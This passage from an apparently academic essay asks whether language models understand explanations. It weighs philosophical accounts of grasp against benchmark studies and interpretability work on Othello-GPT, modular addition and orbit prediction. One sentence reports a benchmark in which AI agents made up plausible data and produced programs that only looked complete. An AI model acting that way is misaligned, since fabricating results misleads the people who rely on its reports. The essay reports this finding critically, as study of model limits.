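A critic can answer that people who read about Napoleon have at least met other human beings. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) calls grounding "a phenomenological achievement of organisms" that encounter a world they have concerns about. On this view, language coordinates with this connection to the world but doesn't create it, and giving a model images and tools would not be enough to ground it.

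How much of this matters depends on the account of grasp. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics from referential semantics, which is about how words refer to things. An inferential theory of grasp might require only inferential semantics. Wilkenfeld's account requires some version of referential semantics, and so does Grimm's, since he thinks people grasp dependences in the world and not just relations between sentences. But neither account seems to require the kind of encounter Cojocariu describes. The cases of Mary and the electrician show that an explanation can go far beyond its user's experience, but they don't show that someone could start with no experience at all.

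### Whether training counts as help

Strevens requires people to recognise instances without help from other agents. A language model's ability to recognise things comes almost entirely from text that people wrote, so one might think it never recognises anything unaided.

But Strevens allows people to learn from a teacher, as long as they can then manage alone, and a model's training seems similar. If the model can classify a new case without consulting anyone, the people who wrote its training text are more like former teachers than like a museum that labels its trilobites for visitors.

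A model can also get help from the question itself. Suppose someone asks a model what started a fire and describes a melted socket, scorch marks spreading from it and a fuse that was too large for the circuit. Choosing those details may be most of what it takes to find the cause, and the person has already done it. A model that received photographs of every room would have to find the socket itself. Strevens doesn't rule out written descriptions, though. He counts merely possible instances, including made-up ones in an astronomy exam, where the examiner also decides what to describe. It seems fair to accept descriptions for models and students alike, as long as they don't give away the answer.

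A similar distinction applies to tools. A model that runs a program to check whether 95,369 is prime is using an instrument, which Strevens allows if the user could figure out how the instrument works. A model that searches for a web page listing the number as prime is getting help from whoever made the page.

A model could also recognise instances by an unreliable sign, such as the word "electrician" if reports of electrical fires usually mention one. Strevens would give this a little credit, as he does for knowing that flamingos are pink, but the sign would mislead the model when a cigarette caused a fire in an electrician's house. His final account requires that whatever lets someone *think about* a property also lets them recognise it, which raises the harder question of whether a model thinks about properties at all.

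Strevens holds that grasp doesn't require justification or the other kinds of security that turn a true belief into knowledge. So a model could grasp a property even if nobody could say whether its training gave it good reasons for anything.

### Whether a model believes anything

Khalifa's account requires true belief, as do most accounts on which grasp is knowledge. Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs, and suggest extending these accounts to other representations with the same causal or explanatory content. The accounts would then apply to models, but understanding would no longer be knowledge in the ordinary sense. Gomes and Shyam's argument also requires belief, because they take knowledge to be justified true belief. Even if text contains enough evidence for knowledge, a model must still be able to form beliefs based on that evidence.

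A functionalist could reasonably credit a language model with believing the oxygen theory of combustion if it used the theory whenever it had to get something right, and changed its answers when it received good evidence against them. The model may also defend the phlogiston theory if someone asks it to. That is a reason to doubt that it believes the oxygen theory, but not a conclusive one, because a chemistry teacher can do the same in a history lesson. The teacher's beliefs show in what she does when she isn't playing a part, such as which theory she relies on when she stores chemicals.

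Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that understanding requires *epistemic commitment*, which means having beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself. He also argues that consciousness would not provide this. Someone could consciously and deliberately copy Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The inscription would mean something to an Egyptologist but not to the copier. So even a conscious model might produce sentences that mean something only to its readers.

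The hieroglyph case shows that being conscious while producing symbols is not enough for understanding them. Bourget can accept this, because in his theory the experience must have the right content, and the copier experiences only the shapes. The case itself gives no reason to think a model is like the copier. Krzanowski's reason for the comparison is that models learn by making text more probable, whether or not it is true. He adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent.

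That is true of fluency, but a model trained on nonsense couldn't give the reason a house burned down. Some current training is also sensitive to truth, since an automatic checker may reward a model only for correct solutions. Krzanowski could reply that the standard of correctness is then the developers', not the model's. But pupils also start by learning their teachers' standards, and he doesn't say what would make a standard the model's own. He grants that commitment could in principle emerge from a complex enough organisation, and claims only that current models lack the mechanisms for it.

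### Understanding without consciousness

On Bourget's theory, if a language model has no experiences and no disposition to have them, it has neither occurrent nor standing grasp. No test result could change this conclusion, and we learn nothing about language models from it beyond what we assumed.

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) use an imaginary chatbot to argue that much of the debate about models depends on this point. Their chatbot, Z, runs on ordinary hardware, and anyone can inspect its code and training data. It does as well as people or better on every language test that anyone will ever devise, apparently without any experience. They ask whether Z understands, and give a definition for each answer:

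- A model *functionally* understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert.
- A model *consciously* understands a task if it functionally understands it and is conscious.

They think many researchers who seem to disagree about the facts are using different definitions. For example, they quote a 2010 passage in which Searle says his Chinese room showed that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". Someone who denies for this reason that Z understands could agree with everyone else about what Z can do.

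Neither definition fits the accounts of grasp very well. The first doesn't allow for degrees, so a student who can explain most house fires would have no functional understanding of them until she matched an expert. The second requires a model to be conscious but doesn't require its experience to have anything to do with the task, so Z would consciously understand chemistry even if its only experience were a constant, faint one of blue. Bourget and McSweeney both require an experience of what the thought is about.

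Block would give a third answer, that it depends on how Z works. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z can't be a lookup table, because there are infinitely many possible questions and a finite machine can store only finitely many texts. Their reply supports Block's point more than it rebuts it, because they defend Z by arguing that its inner workings can't be of the wrong kind.

In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) argue that a system can understand without being conscious. They distinguish the structure of meaning from *phenomenal access* to it, which is what it is like to have a meaning in mind. They say Searle confuses the ability to work with meaning with conscious awareness of it, and that language models have the ability without the awareness. As evidence, they cite work suggesting that mathematics borrowed from quantum theory describes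 how both people and models combine meanings. The distinction is useful and resembles the one between what Mary can explain and what she gains on seeing red. The mathematical similarity is weaker support, because the same equations can describe systems that have little else in common, such as a swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit.

Chen and colleagues mention a compromise, on which experience is a cause of understanding but not part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an accurate mental model of love without having been in love, but the understanding consists in the mental model. On this view, a language model that isn't conscious would lack understanding only where it couldn't form an accurate mental model without experience. It might have trouble with love or grief, but there is no obvious reason it would have the same trouble with faulty wiring.

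Goldstein and Stanovsky also consider the objection that Z is impossible because nothing could do so well without being conscious. Bourget's claim that people can reason robustly only with what they can experience suggests something similar. If it holds for reasoning in general, a model that isn't conscious should fail somewhere when reasoning with a whole explanation in unfamiliar cases. If it doesn't, Bourget could still be right about people, but conscious experience wouldn't be necessary to reason well with an explanation.

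## How language models perform when asked to explain, apply and vary

People who can explain something can usually apply the explanation and say what would happen if things were different, so a short exam can reveal a lot about them. Researchers are testing whether these abilities also go together in language models. The results go out of date quickly, so it matters which models the researchers tested and whether the models could write out their reasoning before answering.

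### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first defined a concept, such as slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. If the definition was correct, the model then had to classify examples, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

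The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still got about 28% of the classifications wrong and failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing examples. (The paper gives the classification error rate as 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.) GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

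Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking them for a definition will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, a correct definition from a model is weaker evidence that it can use the concept.

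The researchers also tested each model's consistency by asking it for an example and then asking, in a separate query, whether the example was valid. The two answers conflicted 11% of the time on average, from about 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a related test, a Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

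A critic objects in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human scores for comparison. This is a fair objection to the claim that no human would answer as the models did. The physics students who can use the force a table exerts in standard problems, but get it wrong elsewhere, do something similar. Still, the critic doubts that people would make as many mistakes as the models.

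Some of the failures may also have little to do with the concepts. Models receive text as tokens, which makes spelling and sound hard for them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", normally because of how they receive the word and not because they can't count. A similar problem could explain bad rhymes, but not the mistakes in game theory.

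The study is about grasping concepts, not understanding why something happened, so it bears most directly on Strevens's account. He would say that a model that can define a concept but often fails to recognise instances of it has a limited grasp of it, like the biology student who could memorise a definition and still not be able to apply it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the models of late 2026 and published the results, but researchers have found similar gaps in models newer than those it tested. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in people's actual circumstances. All 15 were better at comprehending a situation than at working out what it permitted, by 24% on average. The difference was 28–37% for the four weakest models but only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 out of 5 on the first task and 4.17 on the second.

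The size of the gap also depends heavily on the task. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified what characters in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required it to apply this information, such as predicting what the characters would do. On another set of stories, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at one of the harder tasks than at the basic one.

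Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, attributes such gaps to the architecture of language models, which he thinks separates stating a principle from applying it. The results for GPT-6.1-sol make such a fixed limit less likely, though they come from a different test. The gap can still appear in larger tasks. *PRBench* (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents often described the methods well and wrote programs that looked complete, but got the wrong numbers and sometimes made up plausible data.

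Models can also recognise instances that they fail to produce. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers, at least with reasoning switched off. Strevens's one-sided account allows this kind of difference, and people show it too, since they recognise many more words than they could list.

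### Succeeding with the wrong explanation

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations match what makes its actions succeed. In one experiment, a model tried to make a program faster by choosing settings for the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Each time, the model predicted the effect of its change, and Chacón Sartori compared the prediction with the measurements.

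| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its changes would make the program faster by reducing cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program did get faster, by 1.3% at best, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup apparently had another cause. In another case, when a network's training became unstable, the model correctly identified the reason, but its remedy raised the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17.

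Chacón Sartori thinks the difference comes from what the model can observe. The compiler's measurements reveal little about what the processor is doing, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training, which often work. In the network-training task, the model has direct access to the relevant quantities, which helps it find the cause of a problem but not necessarily a fix. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in other ways, including the number of available settings. Checking explanations against measurements is also imperfect, because a measurement can change in the predicted way by coincidence.

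Only one of the two kinds of failure shows a lack of understanding-why. A doctor can understand why a patient is ill without being able to cure them, so an unsuccessful remedy doesn't show that the model failed to understand the instability. A model that makes a program run faster but misidentifies the reason does show a lack of understanding, though its success is closer to what Lenhard calls "pragmatic understanding". Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding also requires the model to act as it does because of the explanation it gives. His results don't directly show whether it did so when the explanation and the action were both correct.

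### Familiar problems with a change

A model might answer a familiar question correctly from memory. To rule this out, researchers change a well-known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. These tests help separate reasoning from recall, though most don't include questions about what would happen if something were different.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did considerably worse than people on the altered versions, and sometimes confidently gave the solution to the original puzzle. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and found that models tended to revert to the normal rules, even after seeing examples of the new ones.

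Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared nine models with 100 people. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Models often invented one anyway:

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
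| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

The researchers then gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. Some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, and less likely to solve its altered version. This is good evidence that memory helped the models with the originals and hindered them with the altered versions.

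However, none of the models used extended reasoning, and they were prompted to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation, while the people had as much time as they wanted. Models that reason at length before answering might detect more often that there is no trick. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the questions right.

Models don't always repeat remembered answers when a question changes. *MemoReason* (2026) changed the numbers and dates in factual documents but kept the familiar names. When four models were asked reasoning questions about the altered documents, only about 2–3% of their wrong answers were the original answer. *ReverseMath* (2026), however, reversed mathematics problems so that they asked for a different quantity, and one model correctly calculated −1 but changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem, on the grounds that a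 number of feet can't be negative. This kind of mistake seemed less common on newer sets of problems, which models have had less chance to memorise.

### What would have happened

Grimm's account requires a person to be able to say what would happen if someone intervened, which is more than noticing that a question has changed. The best-known test of this in language models is CLADDER, released in 2023. A program generates its yes-or-no questions from a description of what causes what and some probabilities. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 originally scored 52.2% and GPT-4 62.0%, when guessing would give about 50%. By late 2026, reasoning models regularly scored over 90%.

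*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that this rise reflects better causal reasoning. The researchers removed the description of what causes what and the background conditions, so that nobody could derive the answers by formal causal reasoning, yet five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A random forest, a fairly simple statistical method, reached 87% after training on superficial features of the questions.

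Many of the questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some factor, then ask whether introducing the factor would make the outcome more likely. A model can nearly always answer these correctly by just comparing the two probabilities, whatever the causal structure is.

The barometer shows why this is a problem. Suppose storms come on 90% of days when the needle is low and on 5% of days when it is high. If someone asks whether forcing the needle down would make a storm more likely, comparing the two numbers gives "yes", but the correct answer is "no". A test in which this comparison nearly always gives the right answer can't distinguish a forecaster who relies on the correlation from one who knows what storms depend on.

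Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned such patterns from copies of CLADDER in their training data. They also found that models with high scores on CLADDER did no better than chance on a similar test called CounterBench. The high scores are therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning. But these findings don't show that the models can't reason causally, since a person given one of the shortened questions might also make the obvious comparison.

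Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, designed a test that is harder to pass by such shortcuts. It uses newly generated computer programs with a hidden number. One of their example programs takes an input x, picks a whole number r from 2 to 8, and returns:

- x + r, if x is over 15 and r is under 5
- r × x, if x is over 15 and r is 5 or more
- r − x, if x is 15 or less.

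Suppose the program returned −4 when x was 10, and the model is asked what the same run would have returned if x had been 20. The model first has to work out that r was 6, since 6 − 10 = −4. It then has to change x to 20, keep r the same, and calculate 6 × 20 = 120. If r is given in the question, the model can skip the first step. The researchers call this easier version *interventional* and the full version *counterfactual*.

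Models including o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual questions. Most of their errors were in working out the hidden number. This step matters for understanding-why because people who ask about a particular event rarely know all the facts. To say whether the house would have burned down with sound wiring, a fire investigator first has to work out from the evidence whether an arsonist was waiting outside.

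These models are now old, and the weakness seems to depend at least partly on training. Rewarding smaller Qwen models for correct answers to counterfactual questions about code made them 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on code and also improved their performance on word problems. Training them to imitate a stronger model's reasoning didn't help in the same way with unfamiliar programs.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 broader questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100. Many weaker answers left gaps between a cause and its supposed effect. The questions came from public sources but have no single answer to remember, so the test measures whether models can build an explanation, not just recall one.

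Half of the score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, and the other half measures how well it covers points on a checklist, so the score isn't a percentage of correct answers. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and its marks agreed fairly well with human judgements. Nobody gave the same questions to people, so it is hard to say whether 65 points is a poor result.

### A new proof

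Mathematics provides stronger evidence that models can draw conclusions in new cases. In December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are linear maps from a space to itself. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, maps its axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude's proof constructs an operator that has no such subspace.

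Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent check of the proof written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can verify. The proof passed three checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

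Neither memory nor a lookup table of earlier answers could have given the model the answer to an open problem, and a long valid proof is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. This supports crediting the model with grasp on accounts that emphasise inference, including the part of Hills's account about drawing conclusions in new cases. If the model isn't conscious, the proof also counts against the idea that all robust reasoning depends on conscious experience, though Bourget can still say that reasoning isn't grasp.

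The result's implications are less clear for Khalifa's account, which requires a reliable ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. The checkers show that the proof is valid, but not how often the model would mistake an invalid proof for a valid one. A valid proof also doesn't always explain *why* a theorem is true. Dividing 95,369 by 63 smaller primes proves that it is prime but doesn't explain much. Asking the model which features of its construction matter, and what would go wrong without them, could test whether it understands why its operator has no invariant subspace.

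People who publish such proofs may need to answer the same questions. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in which one of its authors explains the work.

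A human author who relies on an AI's proof could be like Strevens's student of Newton, who takes the derivation on trust. A video tests whether the author can explain the proof in their own words, which is one of the six abilities on Hills's list. But someone could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. It would be harder to prepare for being asked what would happen if one of the assumptions were false.

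### Whether people fail in the same way

A model that can produce a new proof but gets an altered riddle wrong is hard to describe as simply understanding or not understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single failure would show that a model lacks an ability only if abilities were all-or-nothing. A model can also fail for reasons other than lacking the ability. Van Duijn and colleagues use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, its use on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about what other people believe because she misunderstands the wording, and a model may fail one because it can't answer in the required format.

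This is a good reason not to conclude too much from one mistake, but it can't excuse every mistake. If a model fails whenever a familiar-looking problem has been changed, that pattern shows a limit on what the model can do. A defender of its competence should be able to say what interferes, and show that the model succeeds without it.

People also have systematic weaknesses, but not always the same ones as models. In the riddle study, 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. People more often took a real riddle too literally. Models also contradict themselves in ways that seem unusual for people. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, but it still often misused concepts it had defined correctly. Its mistakes may have been more like those of the person who consistently miscounts the syllables in a haiku.

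The idea that grasp comes in degrees helps with these cases, but a single scale isn't enough. The models averaged 67.9% over all the riddles and the people 65.8%, but they failed on different questions. Strevens's distinction between accuracy and scope describes the difference better, because it also covers which cases someone gets right. Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding fits too, if a model relies on a patchwork of narrow methods.

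For understanding-why, some of these cases should also count for more than others. If a short circuit burned down a house, a model that defines "short circuit" perfectly but thinks the house would have burned down even with sound wiring doesn't understand the fire very well. It would understand the fire better if it could work out what would have prevented it and recognise when the same explanation applies to another house, even if its definition were clumsy.

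## What the internal workings of language models show

A language model that correctly says what would have prevented a house fire might be using a representation of the fire or a huge stock of remembered phrases. The difference matters if grasp requires a usable or compact representation, as on Wilkenfeld's accounts, or if grasp is the state behind an ability. We mostly have to infer such states in people from their behavior. Researchers can record every number inside a language model, and the field of *mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out what those numbers represent.

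### Reading a representation and editing it

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, its *activations*, and the next layer works from that list. Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations represent some fact, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. They usually start with a *probe*:

1. They run the model on many inputs for which they know the answer, and record the activations.
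2. They train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the answer from the activations alone.
3. They test the probe on new inputs.

The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. With only two activations, x and y, a probe might compute 2x − y − 1 and predict "occupied" whenever the result is positive. Activations of 3 and 1 give 4, so the probe predicts that the square is occupied, while 1 and 3 give −2, so it predicts that the square is empty. Real probes do the same with hundreds or thousands of activations.

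A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. A barometer's needle likewise carries information about a coming storm but has no effect on the storm. A powerful enough probe might even compute the information itself. In a board game, for example, the moves determine the position, so such a probe could work out the position from activations that record only the moves.

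Researchers therefore also edit the activations. In the toy example, changing them from 3 and 1 to −0.2 and 2.6 turns the probe's score from 4 to −4. The researchers then let the model finish its calculation and check whether its answer is right for an empty square. This is like moving the barometer's needle by hand to see whether a storm follows. The new answer has to be the right one because damaging a model at random will also change its answers. Wilkenfeld's condition is about what someone can do with a representation, so editing tests it much more directly than probing does.

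### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use results from both methods to argue that language models can have some understanding. They start from the idea that understanding is seeing connections, and distinguish three varieties:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of a single thing or property.
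- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things and properties into facts, and sometimes keeps track of how the facts change.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts under one rule.

Their main evidence for conceptual understanding is a *feature* (a direction in the space of possible activations) that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded most strongly to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model steered every conversation towards the bridge, and even said that it *was* the bridge. The edit shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but an absurd answer is poor evidence that the model has the concept. For Strevens, the feature's selective response to the descriptions and pictures would be better evidence, because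 it suggests an ability to recognise the bridge.

A model can store a fact by connecting features. If it has learned a strong connection from "Golden Gate Bridge" to "in San Francisco", activating the first feature activates the second. This doesn't amount to much understanding, since Pritchard's boy similarly connects the wiring with the fire without understanding how one caused the other. Beckmann and Queloz give a better example of understanding, a model that keeps track of a board game.

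In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the rules or a board. It nearly always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening move they had left out of its training. Those games make up about a quarter of all possible games.

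Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, but more complicated probes identified the state of a square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The researchers then flipped a disc in the model's representation, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. This makes it much less likely that the probes were working out the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reported similar results for later models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and matched the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled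 examples.

Another result from Li and colleagues comes closer to understanding-why. They measured how much each square's representation contributed to the model's choice of move. When a version trained on random games chose C7, the square that mattered was D6, which held the white disc that made C7 legal. The model's choice therefore depended on the same thing as the move's legality. This is roughly what we would hope to find in something that grasps a dependence, although Othello-GPT can only produce moves, so nobody can ask it why C7 is legal.

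### A rule for adding on a circle

The evidence for principled understanding comes from a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The network was trained on some of them and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

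By examining the weights and switching off parts of the network, the researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations:

1. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 making a full circle.
2. It combines the two angles using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

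Here k is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. If k is 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, but the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close. If the network also uses k = 40 and adds the scores, 13 scores 2 and 12 scores only 0.39, but 16 still scores 1.91. The network uses five different values of k, which together give the correct answer a clearly higher score than any other.

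The training procedure penalised large weights, and this seems to have been essential. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the general method, and finally lost the memorised answers, which were no longer needed but still added to the penalty. Beckmann and Queloz think the result has the main features philosophers look for in explanatory understanding, including a true principle, compactness and success in new cases.

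This is good evidence that a network trained only to give the right answers can replace a table with a procedure. It is weaker evidence of understanding-why, because the network could be like the children who multiply correctly without knowing why the method works. Someone who understands why 55 + 71 is 13 on this circle can also say what the sum would be on a circle of 100, but the network learned only sums modulo 113.

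Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding *crystallised* because it stays fixed after training. *Fluid* understanding would involve finding a new principle while working on a problem, and they thought language models were much worse at this. A Claude model settled an open problem in mathematics in December 2026, which suggests that this is no longer a general limit.

### Many mechanisms at once

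Larger models don't usually have one neat method for each task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as doing ordinary arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, favours answers between 4 and 6. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism produces an estimate of about 92, and others compute the last digit, 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the two results together identify 95 as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

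This patchwork of rules is a reasonable method. People also check sums by their approximate size and last digit. Whether it amounts to a grasp of addition depends on how widely the rules apply and whether they fit together, as it did for the person who multiplies using many unconnected tricks.

Even Othello-GPT is less tidy than the editing experiments suggest. A 2024 analysis found that it contains many narrow rules, such as one that updates particular squares when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. The model also seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by that point.

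Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general procedures, which run at the same time with little central control. They compare it to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise. A model can contain a sound mechanism that doesn't always determine its output. One study found a circuit that handled the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but the models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. Another study found that some weights matter for many inputs and others for only a few. Removing the latter made models worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but mostly preserved their logical reasoning.

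On this picture, a right answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, so Beckmann and Queloz think it is less reason to trust a model than to trust a person. They acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but say people can override them and look for simpler explanations. That seems truer of scientists at their best than of people in general. In any case, using a shortcut doesn't rule out grasp. An electrician might suspect the wiring in every old house out of habit and still be able to trace how it started a particular fire. Understanding-why depends on whether the better mechanism is in control when someone needs the explanation.

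### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also use Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

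They then trained the network further on a few examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, though they should have been accurate if it already relied on Newton's law. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of the formulas was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. It leaves out distance, so doubling a planet's distance from its sun would not change the force, whereas Newton's law says the force would fall to a quarter. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

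Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on Othello. Models that they trained further to predict the whole board often got discs wrong, but in ways that left the same moves legal. The models may therefore track only as much of the board as predicting the next move requires. The researchers conclude that the models don't rely on the board in new tasks. That seems too strong, because one of their models identified which player had more discs with 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict Othello moves, but only 75% if it hadn't.

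Two papers from February 2026 give different explanations of the failure with orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, partly blame the way the original network received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it did this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could use. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse. The table shows roughly how much of the variation the probes could account for:

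| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

If r₀ and r₁ are a planet's last two positions and the time step Δt is short, its next position is roughly 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt², where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that can use only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to a, while one that can use a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The ellipse-fitting networks also made better long-range predictions, so rewarding accurate predictions could favour the network that represents less of *why* the planets move as they do.

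*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test was flawed. When the orbit experiment was repeated and the network was probed without further training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the extra training that Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.05. The extra examples covered only one stellar mass, and training on them weakened the network's representations of speed and distance. Such training can also make a network that has learned little look fairly competent. In one network that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova behaves, it reduced the average error in estimating energy from about 140% to 18%.

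This is a serious objection to treating the extra training as a neutral measurement. But a correlation of 0.91 leaves at least 17% of the variation in force unexplained, and if a network stops tracking distance as soon as it gets a new task, its grasp of Newton's law isn't very secure. Neither paper edited the representation of force, so it remains unclear whether the networks used it. One test would be to double the represented force and see whether the predicted orbit bends more sharply. This check is especially important for the probes in Liu and colleagues' study, because the equation above makes the acceleration almost a simple sum of positions that the network handles anyway.

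There is less evidence of this kind about large general models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly, although all three could presumably state Newton's law. *NewtPhys* (2026) covers 66 newer models that process images, and reports that they can often identify materials but struggle to estimate density or mass. Both studies test behaviour, so they don't show what the models represent.

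### How much of a network anyone can read

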